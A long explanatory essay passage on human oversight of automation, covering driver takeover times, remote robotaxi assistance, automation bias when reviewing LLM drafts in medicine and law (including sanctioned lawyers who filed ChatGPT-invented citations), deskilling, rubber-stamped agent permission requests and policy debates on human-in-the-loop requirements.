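When a car sounds an alert because it can't handle a blocked lane ahead, a driver who is reading a message has to notice the alert, look up at the road, understand what is wrong, decide what to do, and then brake or steer. These steps overlap, and her hands may reach the wheel before she understands the problem. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) therefore measures takeover time from the alert to the driver's first deliberate action. Researchers usually count an action as deliberate if the driver turns the wheel by more than two degrees or presses the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way down.

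*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, nearly all of them in simulators. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Drivers took longer when they were holding a device or doing a visual task. They were faster when the situation was urgent, when the alert used sound or vibration, and when they had already done a takeover in the same experiment. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age.

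Because drivers improve with practice, some experiments probably make them look better than they would be on the road, where the first emergency may come after months of uneventful driving. But Liang and colleagues calculated an average of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers in real cars that four manufacturers reported. Those drivers were probably professional testers who were expecting trouble.

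A few drivers take much longer than average to take over from the car. They are the most at risk, because a warning designed for the average driver will be too short for them. At 100 km/h, the car travels 27.8 metres for every second that passes before the driver responds.

| Driver | Takeover time | Distance at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Average across the 129 studies | 2.72 s | 76 m |
| Average older driver who had been reading | 4.33 s | 120 m |
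| Slow older driver who had been reading | 8.0 s | 223 m |
| Slowest driver in a study of unhurried takeovers | 25.7 s | 714 m |

The figures for older drivers come from one of the experiments that Liang and colleagues reviewed, and the slow driver's reaction time is two standard deviations above that experiment's average. Braking hard on a dry road, at about 7 metres per second squared, takes another 55 metres. Suppose the car gives seven seconds' warning of a stationary lorry 194 metres away. The average driver stops with more than 60 metres to spare, but the slow driver reaches the lorry before touching the brake. He would probably react faster in a real emergency, because the situation in that experiment was not urgent.

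A longer warning would help the driver, but only if the software could foresee the problem that early. Liang and colleagues found that very long warnings can make takeovers worse, partly because drivers may treat an early alert as a false alarm. They propose that the car predict how long the driver will need to take over, based on what he is doing and how heavy the traffic is, and add a margin.

All of these times start with an alert or an obvious hazard. At level 2 there may be no alert, so the driver has to notice the problem unaided, as the safety driver in the Tempe crash had to. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) studied what happens then on real roads. They collected 16,446 short recordings of 364 drivers taking over from driver assistance in 99 vehicle models. After removing planned manoeuvres such as turns and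 stops at red lights, they analysed the remaining 6,206 takeovers.

They measured danger by the time to collision, which is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before it. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. Danger therefore often keeps rising after the driver takes over.

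These drivers seem to have been paying at least some attention, since about two-thirds of those who braked or steered began before the assistance had switched off. Even a good driver needs time to reverse a closing gap, and Wang and Zhou had no comparable group who had been driving by hand all along. Their recordings include only drivers who took over, so they can't show how often drivers failed to take over when they should have. The recordings also come from cars that ran or carried openpilot, a driver-assistance system that enthusiasts install themselves, and these drivers may know their cars better than most.

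### Advising a car and driving it

A robotaxi has no driver who can lose concentration, but remote staff still help it. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven US companies about these staff. All seven refused to disclose how often they help the cars, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). California's figures show that Waymo's staff help about four times per hundred rides, but this covers only one company in one state.

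The companies were more willing to describe what the staff may do. Most say that remote workers can only advise. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, told Markey that its lorries follow a suggestion only when they can do so safely. A Waymo worker might suggest a path around an obstacle, but the car's software can reject it. Tesla, however, said its staff can take direct control as a last resort, once the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph.

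| Company | Where remote staff work | What they may do | One-way signal delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | Advise | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad (medians) |
| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | Advise; drive at up to 10 mph as a last resort | Not disclosed |
| Zoox | Several US centres | Advise | 333 ms at worst |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | Advise | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
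| Aurora | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | Advise | Not disclosed |

Waymo also has a tool that lets a specially trained US team move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph. The company told Markey that it had never used the tool outside training.

Delay matters much more for driving than for advising. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. With that delay, a car going 30 mph travels about 13 feet before its remote driver sees a child step into the road. The same delay is usually safe when an adviser is confirming that a road is closed, because the car keeps monitoring for hazards while it waits. The adviser takes longer to read the scene and choose an answer, a matter of seconds according to Waymo.

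Tesla's reports to the federal regulator show that remote driving can go wrong even at low speeds. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes three collisions. In July 2025 a remote worker took over a car that would not move, drove it up a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026 another drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph. In May 2026 a remote operator helping a car leave a dead-end street in Houston hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph, causing minor damage and no injuries.

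In both earlier crashes, a safety monitor in the car had asked for help, so two people were involved and the car still crashed. The reports aren't enough to estimate how risky remote driving is, because Tesla doesn't disclose how often its staff do it without hitting anything. The three cases fit the usual worry that a remote operator sees only what the cameras send and can't feel the car move. They also fit Bainbridge's first point, since the operator takes over only where the software has already failed.

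Advice can also cause harm. The NTSB found that a Waymo passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. The software could have rejected the advice but didn't. A rule that the car always makes the final decision therefore gives less protection than it seems to, because the car requests advice when its software is least certain.

### The San Francisco power cut

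Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. The workload is lighter than that ratio suggests, because the workers don't watch the cars and some of the cars are parked or charging. Each request goes to the next available worker, and Waymo says the software resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone answers. This arrangement avoids the vigilance problem by having the cars request help, but it depends on them not all doing so at once.

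On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. In a filing to California's regulator, Waymo (2026) said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. This caused no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above normal and replies slowed, leaving some cars waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

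A queue of requests can form within minutes. Suppose each answer takes 30 seconds, so that 70 workers can handle 140 requests a minute. Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area at some point that day. If each car sent one request during the same five minutes, the workers could answer 700, and 129 cars would still be waiting. Those cars would block others, which might then need help too. A writer at Stanford CIS, Stanford University's centre for internet law, noticed that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Staff may have to free such cars in a particular order, which is difficult if each request reaches a different worker.

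Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area between noon and 11 pm. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reported this as nearly 1,600 stalled cars, but the figure counts stops, including those in ordinary traffic. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo blames the gridlock mainly on the power cut and the number of dark signals. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, although a city without traffic lights would have had jams anyway.

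Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". That seems right, because the cars did what their designers intended, but the designers had made the cars' caution depend on a small group of people whose workload could multiply within minutes. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to signal to its cars that an area has lost power, so that they send fewer requests. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and takes robotaxis out of service if necessary. If Waymo had done this at the first signs of overload, fewer of its cars would probably have been left in the intersections that evening.

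Too little work can also be a problem. Cummings's research found that companies have to avoid giving dispatchers for self-driving cars either too much or too little to do. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts, with breaks, for trucks that may seldom need help. Waymo encourages tired workers to log out and passes their tasks to someone else, which is easy on a normal day but much harder during a power cut.

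### Monitoring the driver or removing the driver

Defenders of driver assistance argue that cars can make people pay attention. The software can monitor the driver, warn someone who looks away and slow the car if they don't respond. The best evidence for this is that drivers react to warnings. IIHS and its partners followed 14 people who used Tesla's Autopilot for a month. *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech* reports that they drove over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. The drivers responded in about three seconds on average, mostly before the warnings escalated.

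But drivers usually responded by nudging the steering wheel, and many soon learned the timing of the reminders. IIHS's president, David Harkey, concluded that if people learn from a car that a nudge counts as paying attention, they will nudge. The warnings changed what drivers did with their hands, but that doesn't show they were ready to brake. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes is harder to fool and should do more against complacency. It would do less against falling vigilance, since a person can stare at the road and take in very little, and it would not show a confused driver which system was on. The later discussion of human-centred design covers how designers have built such monitoring and what regulators have required.

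Others reply that it is better to remove the driver. Waymo's low rate of injury crashes supports this, since its cars had nobody on board ready to take over. But Walford reports a Hunter College analysis in which Waymo's rate of crashes causing serious injury or death was 1.5 times that of New York City's for-hire drivers. That analysis compares Waymos across the country with drivers in New York, where the streets and traffic are different, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison with drivers in the same places. A comparison of Waymo with well-monitored drivers using good assistance would decide between the two replies, but no one has made one.

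Removing the driver eliminates the sudden takeover, because a level 4 car has to reach a safe stop by itself. But the car also has to detect when it needs help, and it won't request help if it has high confidence in a wrong judgement, as when Cruise's robotaxi misjudged the position of an articulated bus. As the software improves, requests to remote staff will tend to become rarer and stranger, and staff will have less experience of answering them. Waymo retrains its remote workers every six months and uses recordings of real events in their training. Bainbridge recommended simulator practice for the same reason, but warned that simulators can't reproduce faults nobody has foreseen. She thought training should therefore teach general strategies for unfamiliar problems, because an operator who has only learned to follow instructions will have none to follow when such a fault occurs.

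## Why people miss errors in language-model output

Having time to check an LLM's draft doesn't help much if nothing in the text prompts the reader to do so. Someone reviewing a draft usually has more time than a driver supervising a car, often knows the subject well and can look things up. Even so, lawyers file briefs that cite nonexistent cases, and doctors accept diagnoses that a patient's test results contradict.

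### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice, or overlook what it left out, despite other available evidence. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice. For example, an LLM's summary gives a patient's dose as 50 mg, and the doctor renews the prescription at that dose although the chart lists 5 mg. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine didn't warn them. For example, an LLM's list of risks before an operation leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy, and the doctor doesn't check for allergies herself.

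Both forms are older than LLMs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) traces them to research on aviation and monitoring tasks. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviewed studies of AI in diagnosis and found that people read scans much less accurately when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer.

If a machine is more accurate than you are, following its advice may be a sensible policy even though it will sometimes lead you into a mistake you would have avoided alone. Following it becomes bias when you have good evidence against the advice and give that evidence too little weight. A fair experiment therefore has to give people enough information to reach the right answer without the machine.

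### Fluent text with few warning signs

Readers often judge a document by how it is written. A muddled paragraph or a half-finished reference suggests that the writer was rushed or unsure. Readers who rely on these signs can miss an LLM's errors when the text is fluent.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study of how fluent AI explanations affect diagnosis. The written explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing explanation.

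Explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone, but can otherwise increase it, according to the research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). If an LLM proposes a meeting on Thursday at three, the user can quickly check the calendar to see whether everyone is free. But if it summarises a 60-page medical record, the only sure way to find out what it left out is to read all 60 pages, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to the software more as its answers get harder to verify.

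### Professionals given wrong advice

A randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether physicians trained to use AI still miss its errors. The 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, ordinary medical references, or both. Half the physicians got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

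| Average result | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups got good advice. If all the harm came from the altered cases, the reasoning score fell by about 28 points in each. Using ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of the physicians in both groups chose to use it, according to NEJM Clinician.

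The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice left physicians worse off than no advice at all. Its error rate was also artificially high. Physicians in the Columbia study resisted wrong advice, so doctors' vulnerability to it seems to vary with the task and how they receive the advice. Still, the 44 physicians in the trial remained vulnerable after 20 hours of training.

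*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some of them had to use a spreadsheet and interview notes to advise a company on a problem designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. About 84% of the consultants working alone reached the correct answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those using GPT-4. Newer models would probably solve that problem, but the consultants' behaviour matters more, because many of those using GPT-4 trusted a persuasive wrong answer even though they had all the material they needed to find the right one.

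In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) thinks public officials face the same danger. He reports from his own experiments that people rely more over time on systems that give them direct answers, and then miss even obvious errors. He gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it is hard to tell how strong this effect is.

### When assistance improves decisions

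Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave other consultants tasks that GPT-4 handled well, such as developing ideas for a new shoe. With its help, the consultants finished about 12% more tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced better results.

Doctors can also benefit from AI assistance. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 assistance for physician performance on patient care tasks*, gave 92 physicians written cases and asked how they would manage each patient. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those using conventional resources, but took about two minutes longer per case. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a later trial in which AI improved diagnosis whether physicians saw its opinion before or after forming their own.

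Some doctors make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. In an earlier trial that Sánchez reviewed, doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so telling doctors to be more suspicious of AI would not have helped them.

These results are compatible because the average effect of advice depends on how often it is wrong. Suppose correct advice raises a doctor's score by *g* points compared with working alone, wrong advice lowers it by *h* points, and a share *p* of the advice is wrong. The advice helps on average if (1 − *p*)*g* > *ph*, which means *p* < *g*/(*g* + *h*). The trial in Pakistan gives only the sum of *g* and *h*, about 28 points on the assumption above. If *g* were 8 and *h* were 20, the advice would help as long as less than 29% of it was wrong.

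A tool can therefore cause automation bias and still improve decisions on average. But the average may hide serious errors, because eight slightly better treatment plans don't make up for one missed heart attack. Whether the benefit outweighs the bias also depends on what else the doctor knows. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics in which an LLM prepared material before patients saw a specialist. The researchers could not tell from the notes which doctors had received its help, so there was no sign that the doctors had copied its assessments. These specialists had the patient in the room, whereas the physicians in Pakistan had only a written case.

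### Invented cases in court

Lawyers provide the best-documented failures outside the laboratory, because opponents and judges look up what they cite. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually a citation. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in December 2025. By October 10, 2026, the total had reached 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal-data company Vaquill.

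By Vaquill's count, people representing themselves account for 885 of the database's US entries and lawyers for 587, and some entries record only a warning. The number involving US lawyers has grown quickly, from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. Nobody can calculate an error rate from the database, because nobody knows how many briefs lawyers wrote with AI and checked properly, or how many invented citations went unnoticed.

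One order shows in unusual detail how the checking fails. In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026), Judge Julie Robinson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas considered two briefs from a patent dispute over computer cursor images. Lexos's expert witness had used an incomplete definition of "cursor image", and Overstock asked the court to exclude his evidence. The lawyer who drafted the reply had more than thirty years' experience, but his mother and aunt were both dying. He used ChatGPT "as a shortcut" to find supporting cases. For a second draft, he asked it to act as a judge and write an order rejecting Overstock's motion, with supporting case law.

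The resulting brief contained eleven false or misleading uses of legal authority. One case, *Hockett v. City of Topeka*, did not exist, and its case number belonged to a Social Security appeal that Robinson herself had heard. Other citations attributed invented quotations to real cases. Another real case, *Liquid Dynamics*, counted against Lexos, because the court had upheld the exclusion of expert evidence based on a wrong definition.

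Five lawyers signed the briefs, and none of them checked the citations.

| Signatory | What he did before filing | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Drafter, from a second firm | Used ChatGPT twice and did not verify the results | $5,000 fine, removal from the case, duty to report himself |
| Lead lawyer | Did not read the briefs | $3,000 fine, duty to set up checking procedures |
| Senior colleague | Did not read them and was abroad on holiday | $3,000 fine |
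| Local lawyer who filed them | Received them on the day they were due, read them, did not check citations | $1,000 fine |
| Junior colleague | Drafted other parts, corrected typing errors and exhibit numbers | Public reprimand only |

Overstock's lawyers found the errors.

### Why the duty to check was not enough

Under Rule 11 of the US federal rules, anyone who signs a court filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law behind it, and they can't pass that duty to someone else. The lawyers' duty was clear, but the rule didn't give any of the five a reason to suspect these particular citations. The local lawyer told the court that none of the citations "drew [his] attention". He had caught an error in an earlier brief because a citation was visibly incomplete, but ChatGPT's citations had names, dates and page numbers, so he couldn't spot the errors that way.

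Having five people sign the brief made the errors easier to miss, because the others each had a reason to leave the checking to the drafter. The drafter said he had meant to check, but either thought he had already done so or was too distracted to remember. The signatures suggested to the court that five people had reviewed the brief, when nobody had.

The lead lawyer's firm had banned AI altogether. Two of its lawyers seemed to treat the ban as a reason not to worry about checking, although it didn't apply to the drafter's firm. Robinson replied that a ban without training, enforcement or verification was not enough.

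Ignorance of the technology explains only some cases. The lawyer in *Jordan v. CHA* (2025) said she knew that ChatGPT could "hallucinate", but not that it could invent a citation, and she knew that other partners would review her work. In Delaware, by contrast, the lawyer who signed the brief chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* reports that this lawyer left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal and filed the brief without verifying the citations himself. When opponents pointed out the invented quotations, he filed a correction. The judge's order, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), notes that the correction removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. The lawyer later had to pay $2,500.

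That correction shows the limits of a quick citation check. Looking up a name and number will expose an invented case within a minute or so, but somebody has to read a real case to discover that it has been misdescribed. Specialist tools that search legal databases before answering reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which such tools gave false answers 17% to 33% of the time. Newer versions may do better, but Vaquill found around 30 to 40 US cases in the database that named a product sold to lawyers.

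Clients can suffer for these mistakes. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports a case in which ChatGPT invented police testimony.

### Loss of skill

Checking takes skill as well as time. Someone who no longer reads legal cases, or never learned to, will have trouble telling when a description of one is wrong. Bainbridge made the same point about plant operators who lose the practice they need to take over from an automated system.

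The most widely discussed medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. The AI in these studies marks suspicious areas on the video and is not a language model. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. They compared colonoscopies done without AI before the system was introduced with those done without AI afterwards. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones.

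Loss of skill is one possible explanation. But the two groups had different patients, and the researchers did not assign them at random, so something else may have changed over the same months. Sánchez treats the result as a reason to investigate further, which seems right.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after its removal. The seven less experienced doctors found such polyps more often while using AI (39.5%, up from 31.9%), but their skill was unchanged once it was removed, after adjustment for differences between patients.

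This is evidence against a large, general loss of skill, but it doesn't prove that there was none. The margin of error for the experienced doctors allows for a fall to about 23%, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase.

Direct evidence on LLM users mostly concerns learning new skills. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with a programming library they didn't know. Half could use an AI assistant. Those who had used it did not finish significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. Developers who asked it to explain the concepts did better than those who mainly had it write the code. The experiment tested people soon after a short session, so it doesn't show that experienced programmers forget what they know. But some new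 programmers may be learning less than they will need to check an LLM's code.

### Approving an agent's requests

An LLM agent can ask its user for permission before each risky step, such as running a command or changing a file, but a busy agent may ask so often that the user approves requests by reflex. If an agent makes 200 requests a day and one in 2,000 would do serious damage, its user will see a dangerous request about once every ten working days. Reading each request properly for 20 seconds would take over an hour a day, and on most days the user would find nothing dangerous.

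Anthropic (2026) reported in *Claude Code auto mode* that users of its programming agent approved 93% of permission requests. The company says that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The figure alone doesn't prove this, because careful users would also approve most requests if most were safe. To test the claim, someone would have to plant harmful requests among the ordinary ones and count how many of the harmful ones users approved.

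*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), also from Anthropic, suggests that users adapt in a more complicated way. New users let the agent run without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from being "in the loop", where they approve each action, to being "on the loop", where they monitor the agent and step in when needed. That may be a better use of their attention, but a harmful command can run before anyone objects, and these users can grow complacent just as drivers do.

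People who approve an agent's actions one at a time can also miss that the overall plan is unreasonable, because each request can look reasonable on its own. An agent might ask to copy a folder, then to rename the copy, then to delete the original. The user who approves the deletion may not remember that the copy left out half the files.

### What care was possible

Despite these explanations, several of the lawyers were at fault for not checking. They knew that LLMs make mistakes, and they signed their names to the work. The Kansas drafter's family situation makes his lapse easier to understand, but he had realistic ways to avoid it. He had an early draft nine days before the deadline. His brief misused eleven cases, and at 15 minutes per case he could have read the relevant parts in under three hours. As Robinson pointed out, he could also have asked for more time or for help from the other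 lawyers.

The two colleagues who signed without reading have a weaker excuse, since they could have left their names off. The local lawyer had less than a day, probably too little to study every case, but he could have looked up the case names and found that *Hockett* did not exist. The junior lawyer's superiors neither asked nor expected him to review the drafter's research. Robinson found that they had put him in an "untenable position" and did not fine him. In a later Delaware case, a judge fined two lawyers but spared a local one who had received the filing at the last minute, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The judges seem to have considered what each lawyer could realistically have done, even though all had broken the rules.

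The physicians in Pakistan are harder to blame. They had about 12.5 minutes to read each case, form a diagnosis and write out their reasons. They could have worked without ChatGPT, but many had just been trained to use it, and the researchers had planted errors in half the cases. Wrong answers under these conditions show a weakness in how people use advice, but not necessarily a lack of effort.

Suppose a clinic gives a doctor 30 minutes to approve 40 LLM-drafted replies to patients, or 45 seconds each. If checking the medicines in one reply against the patient's record takes two minutes, she can check only 15 and must either sign the other 25 unchecked or leave those patients waiting. It is fair to blame her if she signs a reply with a mistake she would have seen at a glance, or if she never tells anyone that the schedule is impossible, but not for failing to do 80 minutes of checking in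 30. The managers who set the schedule could have worked out the shortfall in advance.

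## What a human in the loop can and cannot do

### What the person is there for

A clinic that requires a doctor to approve every reply an LLM drafts may want her to catch wrong doses, or it may only want her name on the reply so that patients know whom to contact. A doctor with 45 seconds per reply can provide her name but will miss many of the wrong doses, so judging the arrangement requires knowing which purpose her approval is meant to serve.

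Lawmakers who require a human in the loop seldom say what that person is for, according to Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023). Their paper, *Humans in the Loop*, lists nine possible roles.

| Role | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, adjust for unusual cases or counter bias | A doctor sees that a treatment plan assumes blood transfusions, which her patient refuses |
| Resilience | Take over or shut down when the system fails | A pilot takes the controls from a failing autopilot |
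| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | A judge explains the length of a sentence |
| Dignitary | Show respect by having a human decide | An officer hears a claimant before refusing her |
| Accountability | Give others someone to hold liable or blame | A lawyer signs a brief |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risk | An agency appoints a reviewer so that it can tick a box |
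| Friction | Slow the system down | A trader must approve each automated trade |
| Warm body | Protect a job | A driver stays in a lorry that can drive itself |
| Interface | Help people use the system | A clerk helps a visitor with a chatbot |

One person can fill several roles, and the roles can conflict. For example, a law that keeps drivers in automated lorries to save their jobs might cause more crashes. The role also determines which evidence matters. If a doctor is there to correct errors, someone should count how many she corrects. But if an officer is there because claimants deserve a hearing, software's greater accuracy doesn't show that she has failed.

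Approving a finished text is a poor way to fill the role of justifying a decision. In *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand*, Dooling describes a plan by DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, to abolish half of all US federal regulations with 7% of the usual human work. Lawyers would have spent 30 minutes on each rule. Dooling argues that officials with a legal duty to give reasons can't meet it by editing a machine's draft, because people often discover that their reasoning fails only when they try to write it down. Her conclusion seems too strict, since officials could rewrite a draft until the reasoning was their own, though they could rarely do that in 30 minutes.

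### The MABA-MABA trap

Lawmakers often add a person to an automated system because software handles unusual cases badly and people handle them well, but they don't design the combined system. Crootof and colleagues call this mistake "MABA-MABA", after the lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at" that engineers have used since the 1950s to divide up work. Automating part of a job changes the rest of it, as Bainbridge found in industrial plants. An officer who would spot an odd case when working alone may miss it after approving 300 routine ones.

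Giving people more control can make a system more dangerous. In August 2017 the US destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with another ship, killing ten sailors. The destroyer's new navigation system had been making errors, so the captain ran it in manual mode. He didn't know that this removed safeguards and let helmsmen transfer the steering to another station without realising it. The display that showed which station was steering used such small type that neither helmsman noticed the transfer. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system.

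A person can also have the authority to overrule a system but a strong reason not to. Many US states require doctors to consult an algorithm before they prescribe opioids. The company behind it says its score doesn't replace the doctor's diagnosis, but a doctor who overrules a high score risks prosecution for overprescribing.

Crootof and colleagues recommend that regulators set requirements for the person and the machine together. These would cover what the display shows, how control passes between the two, how much training and time the person gets, and whether she can overrule the software without being punished. If a failure leaves the person too little time to respond, they accept that an automatic safe stop may be better than handing her control.

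### Green's survey of 41 policies

Government rules have mostly not followed this advice. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies and sorted them by what they ask of people:

- Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means.
- Fourteen emphasise discretion, meaning that an official may overrule the software.
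- Seven call for "meaningful" human input. They suggest that the official must be able to disagree, understand how the system works, and weigh all the relevant information.

Green's first finding is that people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them. An agency can escape a ban on "solely" automated decisions by having someone click "approve". Discretion helps only if people overrule the right outputs. London police officers using live facial recognition thought the software's matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges overruled software that predicts reoffending, but often to detain people it had recommended releasing, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Even "meaningful" input may not help. In several experiments, explanations of an algorithm's advice made people trust the advice more when it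 was wrong. Training has reduced automation bias but not eliminated it.

Green's second finding is that human oversight policies make flawed systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, the judge's freedom to ignore it isn't enough to justify using it. The policies also turn officials into "moral crumple zones", because an agency can credit the software when things go well and blame the official when they don't.

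Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to publish a report on whether it should use one. Green would ban some uses, including police facial recognition. For the rest, the report would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how reliable the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is reliable, the agency could rely mostly on the algorithm. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people would decide by default, and the agency could add the algorithm only if experiments showed that it improved their decisions. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report.

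### Replies to Green

One reply to Green draws on Crootof and colleagues' list of roles. Much of his evidence concerns accuracy, but a person may be there to hear an appeal or slow the process down. This reply narrows Green's first finding but leaves the second intact, because an officer who is supposed to hear claimants but only forwards the software's refusals also makes a bad system look acceptable. Spatola calls this kind of human review "procedural theater".

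Some of the evidence on accuracy also counts against Green's view. He cites a study of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose staff overrode many of its errors. Crootof and colleagues describe software that Michigan used to accuse people of unemployment fraud. An audit found that 93% of the accusations no person had reviewed were wrong, compared with 44% of those someone had reviewed. The audit didn't assign cases to reviewers at random, so the reviewers may have had easier ones. Even if they did cause this large improvement, more than four in ten of the accusations they reviewed were still wrong. Human review was no substitute for fixing or scrapping the software, which is Green's main point.

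Better design may also make oversight work. Green accepts that people use algorithms better when they must make a preliminary decision before seeing the software's advice. He doubts that such measures can fully solve the problem, since agencies often adopt software because it is more accurate than the people they then ask to check it.

Green's own proposal also relies on human oversight, and a city council can approve a vendor's report without scrutiny as easily as an officer can approve a refusal. But the council has months to prepare for one public decision, while the officer makes thousands in private. Delay is a more serious problem, because if software would wrongly refuse fewer claims than current staff do, families lose money every month the council waits. Green's demand for evidence is easier to defend, because an agency could run a basic test cheaply by planting known errors among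 ordinary cases and counting how many its officers find. Spatola suggests repeating such tests after people have used a system for some time, when they may have become less vigilant.

### When checking adds errors

Such a test should also count the correct outputs that reviewers spoil. Suppose a system gets a share *e* of its outputs wrong. A reviewer corrects a share *d* of those errors, but changes a share *f* of the correct outputs into wrong ones. The error rate after review is:

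*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

For illustration, suppose the reviewer corrects half the errors (*d* = 0.5) and spoils 2% of the correct outputs (*f* = 0.02).

| System's error rate | Error rate after review |
|---|---|
| 20% | 11.6% |
| 10% | 6.8% |
| 1% | 2.5% |
| 0.1% | 2.0% |

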